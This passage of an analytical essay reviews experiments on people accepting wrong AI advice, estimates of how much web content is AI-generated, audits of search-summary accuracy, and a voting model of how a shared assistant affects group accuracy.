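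People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers at the end of the task, rating their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent for people without it. Because about half of the advice was wrong, their average accuracy was only about 51 percent, 5 points above the group without AI. The 11.7-point gap in confidence was therefore about twice the gap in accuracy. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than people who received fewer.

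### Time pressure, money and feedback

People in a hurry might check less. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they wanted. Everybody had the assistant on all but one puzzle, which was placed at random and served as the baseline.

The time limit reduced accuracy on that unaided puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 percent when the assistant was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Some of the drop is probably due to people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. Hurried people followed wrong advice about as often as unhurried people did (72 and 75 percent of consultations), so there is little sign that time pressure made them more gullible. Hurried people with a correct assistant did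 much better than unhurried people without one, but people chose whether to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The third experiment tested a possible remedy. Half of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received neither money nor feedback.

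| | Correct without AI | Correct, assistant right | Correct, assistant wrong | Wrong advice rejected after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

The participants with incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often, and they followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 percent against 87.6). This is the most encouraging result in the three experiments, because participants became better at telling right advice from wrong rather than more suspicious of all advice.

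It is only a partial remedy, though. When these participants asked for advice and got a wrong answer, they still accepted it well over half the time. Wrong advice also lowered their performance by 18.7 points relative to the matching baseline, compared with 11.7 points for the others. That makes sense, because people who try harder solve more puzzles alone, so they have more correct answers to lose. The difference between the two drops is only a rough estimate, since both baselines rest on a single puzzle per person.

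The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Having money at stake may have made people more cautious, and the feedback may have taught them that the assistant is often wrong. Only the caution is likely to be common outside a laboratory, where people often care about being right but seldom find out within seconds whether they were.

### Who resists wrong advice

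Shaw and Nave then pooled the three experiments and looked at the cases where someone consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer. People followed the wrong answer 73.2 percent of the time, rejected it and found the right one 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer 7.1 percent of the time. The share who rejected the advice and got the puzzle right rose to 37.1 percent with incentives and feedback, and fell to 6.2 percent under time pressure.

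Trust in AI predicted susceptibility to wrong advice better than any other factor measured. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant without realizing it had misled them.

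People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less and did better on the puzzles where it was wrong, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. They were better in the pooled data, where people who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of thinking had about half the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle.

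### Giving up on "I don't know"

In these experiments, Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people ended up right or wrong. But someone who doesn't know the answer can also suspend judgment, which is often sensible. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still suspend judgment when an AI will supply an answer.

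In five experiments, 3,132 people faced the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or a character's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Three stronger models often answered correctly, but all failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a woman drives in an Italian comedy. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

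In the first experiment, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model. They suspended judgment on 6 percent of the questions, compared with 36 percent for people without AI. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment using recorded answers from the model. This time the figures were 3 percent with AI and 44 percent without it.

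Some of this "suspension" was probably lack of effort rather than careful doubt. The coders counted blank responses and random typing as well as "I don't know", and the survey's basic pay was 30 pence. Someone who doesn't want to think about a question may leave it blank if there is no AI, and copy the AI's answer if there is. Even so, the result is a wrong answer where there would have been a blank.

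The other three experiments added small stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence after each question. In another, they saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. In the last, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do at the top of many search results.

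Marcoccia and colleagues report the share of correct answers, but someone who acts on these answers needs to know the share that are wrong. Calculating that share depends on whether "correct" means correct out of all six questions or only out of those a person answered. It appears to mean all six, because someone who declined every question would otherwise have no score, and the analyses leave out at most one person for missing data. The share of wrong answers is then 100% minus the shares of correct answers and suspensions (declined questions). Each cell below gives the figure without AI, followed by the figure with it.

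| Experiment | Stakes | Suspended judgment | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings (812 people) | None | 17.3% → 1.4% | 27.6% → 10.0% | 55.1% → 88.6% |
| | 10 cents | 21.1% → 1.8% | 33.4% → 17.3% | 45.5% → 80.9% |
| With reminders of the stakes (843 people) | None | 31.7% → 1.7% | 27.8% → 10.5% | 40.5% → 87.8% |
| | 10 cents | 40.7% → 7.8% | 26.9% → 16.0% | 32.4% → 76.2% |
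| With unrequested advice (853 people) | None | 34.5% → 1.2% | 27.1% → 7.2% | 38.4% → 91.6% |
| | 10 cents | 39.3% → 7.1% | 27.1% → 14.3% | 33.6% → 78.6% |

In the experiment with unrequested advice and no stakes, correct answers fell by about 20 percentage points, but wrong answers rose by about 53. The other 33 points came from people suspending judgment less often. Counting only correct answers would have missed most of the harm. Even if "correct" meant correct out of the questions people answered, wrong answers would still have risen from roughly 48 to 92 percent.

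When there were no stakes, people who could consult the AI got 10 percent of the questions right, but their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people who couldn't consult it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI suspended judgment less often in this experiment than in any of the others.

Financial stakes helped a little. With stakes, people asked for advice on 4.5 to 4.9 questions out of six, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without. People with AI access also got more answers right with stakes in all three experiments. Stakes had little or no effect on how often people suspended judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would make people more willing to suspend judgment, and that AI access would weaken this effect. They found no sign of the weakening in any of the experiments, as AI access reduced suspension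 by about the same amount with and without stakes.

In the experiment with reminders, the payment rule implies that participants with AI access lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost nothing.

Some of the advice that was meant to be wrong was correct. Participants received one of three recorded answers to each question at random, and one of the answers about the film *Momo* was that its turtle is green, which the study's answer key accepts. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored between 5 and 6 percent on average. The people who saw unrequested advice with no stakes scored 7.2 percent, which is hardly better. Because of this flaw, the results slightly understate the effect of wrong advice, and that group's score looks even more like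 the result of simply adopting the advice.

### Summaries that change the tone

People can also get bad advice from a summary that contains no false statements but changes the tone of the original. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), by Abeer Alessa and colleagues, tested this with product reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI-generated summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals.

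The paper describes people as 32 percent more likely to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is 60 percent, based on the more exact figures of 83.7 and 52.3 percent in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

However, the researchers had picked summaries with rare, extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), measured how four models summarized 1,000 reviews of electronics. Only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6 to 7 percent of summaries for three of the models and 21 percent for the fourth. So the usual distortion would, if anything, make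 a product sound less attractive.

The purchase experiment therefore shows that readers respond to a summary that reverses the tone of its source, but it provides little evidence about the average effect of AI summaries on shopping. It also measured only what people said they would buy, not what they actually bought or whether they would have regretted it. As in ordinary use, the people who read a summary hadn't seen the original review, so they had nothing to check it against, whereas someone given advice on the bat-and-ball puzzle can check it by doing the sum.

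### Professionals with wrong advice

The clearest numbers on how experts respond to wrong AI advice come from radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying mammogram findings. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

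| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The test was fairly realistic in one respect, since the supposed AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms. The radiologists also had the image in front of them and the training to read it.

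This comparison of right and wrong suggestions doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any, though. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60 percent of the mammograms correctly alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20. If they would have rated 50 percent correctly, the two effects were about equal. The 60-point gap is the sum of the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice. The readers also knew they were in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their ratings.

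*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study with a no-AI baseline. Among 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct recommendations raised their chance of a correct decision "by a factor of ten", which presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10 percent can't rise tenfold. The same review reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that giving reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong one.

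The mammogram suggestions were ratings without the fluent explanations that a language model provides. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians used an advanced language model for diagnosis. Even when the model was wrong, they showed significant automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. So the effect isn't limited to older software or to ratings without explanations.

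Some evidence from clinics suggests, by contrast, that doctors don't simply copy AI advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot for patients on their way to a specialist. Because the researchers worried that doctors would copy its assessments, they trained a classifier to distinguish notes written with PreA's help from notes written without it. The classifier did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

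This suggests that doctors with real patients don't automatically let AI do their reasoning. But the trial included no planted errors. If PreA's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway, the doctors' notes would look alike whether they had copied the assessments or ignored them. The trial is evidence against large changes in ordinary practice, but much weaker evidence about what a doctor would do when the chatbot was wrong.

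### Reasonable deference and failure to check

Following wrong advice isn't always a failure of judgment. If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time and a person alone would be right 60 percent of the time, then someone who always follows it will sometimes be wrong because of it, and is still acting sensibly. Whether it is worth checking an answer depends on what the check costs and what it might prevent. Suppose that an assistant is wrong with probability e, that a check would catch a wrong answer with probability d, that a mistake costs L and that the check costs c. Checking is worthwhile if

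e × d × L > c

For example, if 5 percent of answers are wrong and a check catches half of the errors, checking prevents a mistake 2.5 percent of the time. If a mistake costs $10, the check is worth 25 cents on average, and few people would spend five minutes on it. If a mistake costs $10,000, the check is worth $250, and skipping it is much harder to justify.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because their AI was nearly always wrong, the sharp drop in suspended judgment can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. I don't think this follows if we are judging the participants, who had to decide with what they knew at the time. Nobody had told them that the AI was unreliable on these questions, and they got no feedback that would have revealed it. Someone whose assistant usually gets simple factual questions right had a decent reason to believe the AI about a football shirt.

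The fall in correct answers is better evidence that something went wrong. People with AI access answered more questions and got fewer right, so some must have abandoned an answer that would have been correct. But average confidence without AI was only about 30 out of 100, which suggests many of those correct answers were hunches. Giving up a hunch for a trusted source is often reasonable too.

The puzzle experiments are stronger evidence that people fail to check. Checking an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no outside information, so c is tiny and d is close to 1. In the experiment with feedback, participants could also see that following the assistant often led to a wrong answer. They would have solved about 64 percent of the puzzles alone, and the assistant was right about half the time, so deferring to it was a poor policy. Yet when they consulted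 it, they still accepted 58 percent of its wrong answers. However, seven puzzles gave them little time to learn how reliable it was.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be a sensible policy when the AI is statistically better than the person. But they counted every case of following wrong advice as surrender and did not observe how much thought went into it, so their measure can't be used to separate sensible surrender from careless surrender. A participant who worked through the explanation and found it persuasive is counted the same way as one who pasted the answer without reading it. Incentives may help people who don't check, but people who check and are still fooled need better advice or more skill.

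It is also unclear how much of this is specific to AI, because none of these experiments gave a comparison group the same wrong answers from a human expert or a search engine. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, which would make deference to AI unusually strong. However, that research used different tasks, and someone who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle is has no prior opinion to weigh against the advice.

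People might also behave differently when the AI is usually right, as it is for many questions. They may check its answers less because they rarely find errors. But they can follow a larger share of its wrong answers and still make fewer mistakes overall. If an assistant is wrong half the time and people follow 80 percent of its wrong answers, they adopt 40 wrong answers per 100 consultations. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time and they follow 95 percent of its wrong answers, they adopt fewer than 5. The radiologists came closest to using an AI that is usually right, but their supposed AI still made mistakes on 30 percent of the mammograms after the first ten.

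Large stakes are also untested. The incentives in these experiments were 10 or 20 cents per question and a small lottery. Even those had some effect, so people facing surgery or a large investment might check much more carefully. But many high-stakes answers are hard to check. A patient can't verify a dose with simple arithmetic, as one can with the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify.

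## Where unreliable AI output reaches real decisions

In the experiments on wrong advice, researchers gave people wrong answers. Outside a laboratory, a false AI-generated statement worsens a decision only if an AI system produces it, somebody sees it, that person believes it, and the belief changes their choice. Reports about slop often go straight from the first step to the last. But a false article may have a million readers or none, a reader may not believe it, and someone who does might have made the same choice without it.

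Researchers know most about production, because anyone can download a large sample of the web. Decisions leave much less of a public trace.

### How much of the web is AI-generated

For the largest count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that rescans the public web roughly once a month. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

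Other counts give quite different figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covered only newly published websites, and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing company Graphite, covered only new articles.

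| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
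| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites in English | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 50% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from what each study counted. Counts of new pages come out higher because the web as a whole includes many old pages that AI could not have written. Studies also define AI content differently. Graphite counted an article only if most of it was AI-generated. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of AI-dominated websites, cites a report from the marketing company Ahrefs titled "74% of New Webpages Include AI Content", which presumably also counts pages with only a little AI content.

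All of these figures depend on detectors, programs that look for differences between human and AI writing. Some learn from labelled examples, and others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A detector can wrongly flag human text (a false alarm) or fail to flag AI text (a miss). Suppose it flags a share f of all pages, has a false-alarm rate a on human pages, and catches a share s of AI pages. The true AI share p is then

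p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Visokay and colleagues estimated false alarms by running their detectors on pages from before 2022, where almost any flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. They estimated misses using collections of texts whose origin was known. In one collection, the detector caught 72 percent of fully AI-generated texts in English but only 36 percent of those in other languages.

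If such a detector flagged 20 percent of English pages, the formula would put the true share of AI pages at 23 percent. If the detector caught 90 percent of AI pages rather than 72, the estimate would fall to 18 percent. The catch rate is the weakest point in the method. Nobody knows which pages on the real web are AI-generated, so researchers have to estimate the catch rate from essays and articles that may not resemble those pages. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model that allows for differences between kinds of page, but it has the same weakness.

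The gap between 33 and 10 percent for English pages is harder to explain, since both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram and took their samples about a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for AI pages their detector missed, and they set a stricter cutoff that flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. If the detector still caught 72 percent of AI pages at that cutoff, correcting their figure would raise it only to about 13 percent. The correction would raise it to 33 percent only if the detector missed almost three quarters of AI pages.

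A stricter cutoff misses more AI text, and Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text, so these choices may account for part of the difference. Pew Research Center checked its results by running a commercial detector from the same company on 62,370 pages, and the two detectors agreed 96 percent of the time. Some of that agreement may reflect shared errors, because Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and a later version of the commercial detector tend to miss the same texts. A cautious estimate is that between a tenth and a third of English-language pages contain a noticeable amount of AI text.

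Both figures are far below some earlier predictions. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report that estimated 90 percent of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed close to half since early 2025. The share across the whole web can still rise towards that level as new pages accumulate.

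Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as its share of AI-generated text rose. A language model picked out up to five factual claims from each page in a sample, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of refuted claims (correlation −0.19, not statistically significant). Yet about 75 percent of 303 US adults agreed, at least somewhat, that they were meeting false information more often as AI content spread. The published percentages for that question add up to 110, so the 75 percent figure may be a little off.

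The accuracy test was small, and its sample ended in May 2025. Each person checked claims from five pages, which makes at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With so few pages, a moderate rise in errors would be hard to tell from noise. The test is decent evidence against a collapse in accuracy but weak evidence against a slow decline.

People published plenty of bad content without AI, as the teenager who filled the Scots Wikipedia with pseudo-Scots did. If an AI-generated buying guide replaces one that a bored freelancer wrote without trying the products, its readers may be no worse off.

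### How much of it people see

AI text is most common on websites that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. The lowest tier contains 90 percent of sites, mostly those of small businesses, local organizations and individuals, and 27.5 percent of its pages contained AI text. The share was 11.6 percent in the top tier, which consists of a few hundred sites such as Wikimedia's and the European Union's. It was 5.8 percent on US government sites and 29.5 percent on .com sites.

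PageRank is also a crude measure of exposure, since it approximates how much time someone following links at random would spend on a site. Between 2019 and 2026, the top tier held about 4 percent of pages but 30 percent of this exposure. Weighting each tier's AI share by its exposure gives an overall AI share between 15 and 21 percent, compared with 24 percent when every page counts equally. The range is wide because Visokay and colleagues give exact AI shares for only some of the tiers.

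People search, open apps and scroll through feeds rather than following links at random. Common Crawl can't reach most social media, so the estimate omits some of the places where people complain most about slop.

Search rankings reflect what people read more closely than the number of articles published does. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that 14 percent of articles ranking in Google were AI-generated, although AI produces about half of new articles. In *Does AI content rank well in search?*, Loktionova (2026) analyzed 42,000 blog posts for the marketing company Semrush and found purely AI-generated content in the top position 9 percent of the time and human-written content 80 percent.

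These companies sell services to people who want to rank well, and their figures don't show that Google penalizes AI text, since new sites rank poorly whoever writes them. Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* argues that AI content and bad content merely overlap a lot, and found that 5.3 percent of pages in the top three positions were entirely AI-generated. The reason for a page's ranking hardly matters to a reader's decisions. AI articles reach the top often enough that a regular user of Google will meet them, but much less often than one would expect from how many there are.

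Counting AI-generated pages, or even their appearances in search results, can greatly overstate how many people read them. Search Engine Land describes an experiment in which marketers put 2,000 AI-generated how-to articles on new websites and then left the sites alone. Within three months, the articles had appeared in search results more than 526,000 times but had received only 782 clicks, about one for every 670 appearances. Their rankings then collapsed. New sites usually get few clicks, and the marketers had no matching set of human-written articles, so the experiment can't show whether AI-generated articles get fewer clicks than human-written ones.

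People sometimes reject AI content. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports figures from CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that game developers and film editors use. AI generated one in six of the models on sale, but these brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. The average AI-generated model earned about an eighteenth as much as the average human-made one. Lower prices may explain some of the difference, and the figures come from the company itself. It is also easier for a buyer to see that a 3D model is badly made than to tell that a factual answer is wrong.

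People watch some slop because they enjoy it. In *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) summarize a meeting of 20 experts at Columbia University and describe Italian Brainrot, a genre of AI videos about absurd characters such as a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head. Viewers are unlikely to make worse decisions because they believed such a character was real. Some political slop is similar. The AI videos that Iranian diplomatic accounts posted in 2026 were meant to mock and provoke more than to convince anyone of a false claim, though mockery can also change opinions.

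Platforms can expose young children to AI-generated videos by recommending them automatically. Weedon and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation from February 2026, which analysed over 1,000 short YouTube videos recommended to young children and found that the platform heavily promoted AI-generated ones. One channel has produced up to 50 videos a day and has millions of views. This is good evidence of exposure, but pediatric researchers fear harm to children's development, which is a serious concern but a different one from people acting on false information.

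### The accuracy of answers people ask for

A search summary answers a question the user has just asked and often appears above the ordinary results, so it doesn't have to compete for readers as an article does. Its accuracy therefore matters more than that of a typical web page.

The AI company Oumi tested Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, the same set of factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. The summaries answered 85 percent correctly in October 2025, when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91 percent in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of wrong answers fell by two fifths.

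Over the same period, the share of correct answers that users could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37 to 56 percent. The *Times*, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*, calls such answers "ungrounded", meaning that the linked websites didn't completely support them. If errors become rarer and links become less useful, users have less reason to check an answer and are less likely to find out whether it is correct when they do.

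Google replied that the study had "serious holes". The study is limited by its use of SimpleQA, a fixed benchmark of questions with short, known answers. People also ask Google for opinions, directions and advice, and the error rate on those searches could be higher or lower. Çelebi (2026) notes that Oumi's testing relied on AI tools, which can also make mistakes.

As The Decoder points out, the audit also doesn't show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. Some would have clicked on a wrong page or given up, so a summary that is wrong 9 percent of the time could still be an improvement.

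Fortune (2025) reports on an earlier test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search and Gemini, by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. When asked to cite news articles, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60 percent of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty. This error rate is much higher than the figure from Oumi, but the two aren't directly comparable, because citing an article correctly is a different task from answering a factual question, and companies have replaced the March 2025 models several times since. The result still shows how often a tool could point a reader to the wrong source while sounding certain.

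Health questions are harder to score because the right answer often depends on the person who asks. Google's search guidelines set a higher standard for topics that could affect someone's health, finances or safety. However, Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a mid-2026 assessment of the AI features on children's accounts, notes that neither Google's family safety guidance nor its search content policies mention AI Overviews. A good average score on factual questions is not very reassuring if the remaining errors are in answers about medication.

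These audits measure only the answers shown on screen. None of them followed the people who read the answers, so they provide no evidence about what those people believed or did. In the laboratory experiments, participants followed wrong advice most of the time, but they had not chosen the questions and had very little at stake.

### Decisions on record

The best evidence that a decision changed comes from individual cases. Four of them differ widely in the harm done and the strength of the evidence.

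| Case | How the problem came to light | What had already changed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented books in the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list | People noticed after the list was in print | The newspaper had published it |
| Halloween parade in Dublin that did not exist | No parade came | Thousands of people had gone to the city centre |
| Parents who gave up prescribed treatments after seeing AI advertisements | A Reddit user wrote about it | They had stopped the treatments |
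| Caine Prize for African Writing, October 2026 | A journalist reported that a detector had flagged the winning story | The organisers had awarded the prize |

The Dublin case is the clearest. People went because they believed there would be a parade, and without the website that promoted it they would presumably have done something else that night. They found out within hours that there was no parade, and most lost no more than an evening.

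The parents' decision could have done far more harm, but the evidence for it is much weaker because it comes from a single anonymous post. The parents may have had other reasons for stopping treatment, and it is not known whether they later resumed it or became ill.

In the *Sun-Times* case, the newspaper clearly made a bad decision. The direct harm to readers was probably small, because anyone who tried to order one of the invented books would soon have found out that it didn't exist. The mistake may have done more damage to the newspaper's reputation.

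The Caine Prize case is unresolved. According to Visokay and colleagues, a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated, the organisers put the story under review, and the author denies using AI. Either AI-generated text got past the judges, or the detector, which is itself an AI tool, put a writer under suspicion with a wrong result.

Cases like these become public because someone noticed a problem, which is much more likely in some settings than in others. When a lawyer cites an invented precedent, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look it up. When a government report contains fabricated references, specialists who know the literature can check them. But when someone asks an assistant about a clause in a lease or a rash on a child's arm, usually nobody else sees the answer. Public cases therefore overrepresent errors that are easy to catch. Their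 number can't be used to estimate the total number of errors, and finding only a few public cases wouldn't show that the total is small.

### Poor AI work in the office

At work, a decision-maker may receive unrequested AI output from a colleague. Researchers at Stanford University and a workplace consulting firm surveyed 1,150 workers about "workslop" and published the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. They defined workslop as work content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward, as quoted in 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*. Workers said they spent more time fixing such material and came to see the colleagues who sent it as less creative, capable and reliable.

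All of this is self-reported. The workers judged whether AI had produced a document and whether it was any good, and they estimated from memory how much time they had lost to it. Someone who already dislikes AI, or a particular colleague, may be quick to call a dull memo workslop. The consulting firm works on workplace performance, so it has some incentive to find a performance problem, although that doesn't make the finding wrong.

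Like the Reddit complaints about slop, the survey could capture only material that people had recognised as poor. A manager who realises that a report is empty and redoes it loses an afternoon, but the final decision may be no worse. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that poor AI work reaches people and wastes their time, but it contains almost no evidence on whether it leads to worse decisions. In June 2026, Weedon and colleagues still described the effects of workslop in terms of what "emerging discussions" suggested, and called for more research.

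### From volume to harm

Claims that the harm is already widespread usually rest on multiplying an error rate by a volume of use. Popular Science's *Study*, an article about Oumi's audit, applies an error rate of about 10 percent to the roughly five trillion searches that Google will process in 2026 and gets tens of millions of questionable answers an hour. Çelebi gives the figure as more than 57 million. The arithmetic is right, since five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour. But it assumes that every search produces an AI summary and that summaries are wrong as often on everyday searches as on benchmark questions. Even if both assumptions were true, the estimate would only count the wrong answers shown to users and wouldn't measure their effect on decisions.

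The number of worse decisions depends on how often a wrong summary leads someone to make a worse choice than they would have made without it. If that happens once in 10,000 wrong summaries, 57 million an hour would cause about 137,000 worse decisions a day. If it happens once in ten million, they would cause about 137. Nobody has measured this rate, and many wrong summaries concern facts that no decision depends on. At this volume, wrong summaries very likely lead some people to make worse decisions every day, but without the rate we can't tell whether it's hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands.

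The claim that harm is already widespread is mostly an inference. Researchers have measured how much text on English web pages is AI-generated, to within a factor of about three, and how accurate some search summaries are on one kind of question. They have rough measures of how many people see AI-generated pages. The evidence that this content changes beliefs comes mainly from laboratory studies, and the evidence that it changes decisions in everyday life comes from a few individual cases.

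Google could fill the gap much more easily than outside researchers. It could withhold AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group of users and compare how often the two groups repeat a search, return a purchase or cancel a booking. These are imperfect signs of a bad decision and would miss most bad medical decisions, but they would measure what people did after reading an answer.

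## Whether many people's errors cancel or add up

Multiplying an error rate by a volume of use treats every decision as separate, which is reasonable for many decisions. Suppose 101 people face the same choice between two treatments, and each would choose correctly 60 percent of the time alone. On average, about 40 choose wrongly. Now suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of following an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time, and otherwise decides alone. Each person is then right 66 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8), and the average number of wrong choices falls to about 34.

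The average number of wrong choices is the same whether people all use one assistant or each use a different one. Sharing an assistant only makes the number more variable, with about 28 wrong choices when the assistant is right and 59 when it is wrong. This variability matters if harm grows faster than the number of mistakes, for example if everyone who chose badly needs the same hospital in the same week.

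### A vote among 101 people

When people pool their judgments, sharing a source can do much more damage. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the favourable case in 1785, for a group that picks one of two options by majority vote. In his jury theorem, every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If voters still err independently but each is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single voter, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

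For 101 voters who are each right with probability q, the chance that at least 51 are right is

M(q) = Σ C(101, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

Suppose the voters now use the shared assistant as before. When the assistant is right, each voter is right with probability 0.72, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the assistant is wrong, each voter is right with probability only 0.42, and the majority is right about 5 percent of the time. Because the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 81 percent of the time. Each voter is more accurate than before, but the majority is now wrong 19 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

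If the assistant is right with probability a and each voter follows it with probability r, the general formula is

group accuracy = a × M(0.6(1 − r) + r) + (1 − a) × M(0.6(1 − r))

Each cell below gives a single voter's accuracy, then the majority's. Without the assistant, these are 60 and 98 percent.

| Chance that a voter follows the assistant | Assistant right 80% | Assistant right 95% | Assistant right 99% |
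|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62%, 96% | 64%, 99% | 64%, 99.6% |
| 30% | 66%, 81% | 71%, 95% | 72%, 99% |
| 60% | 72%, 80% | 81%, 95% | 83%, 99% |

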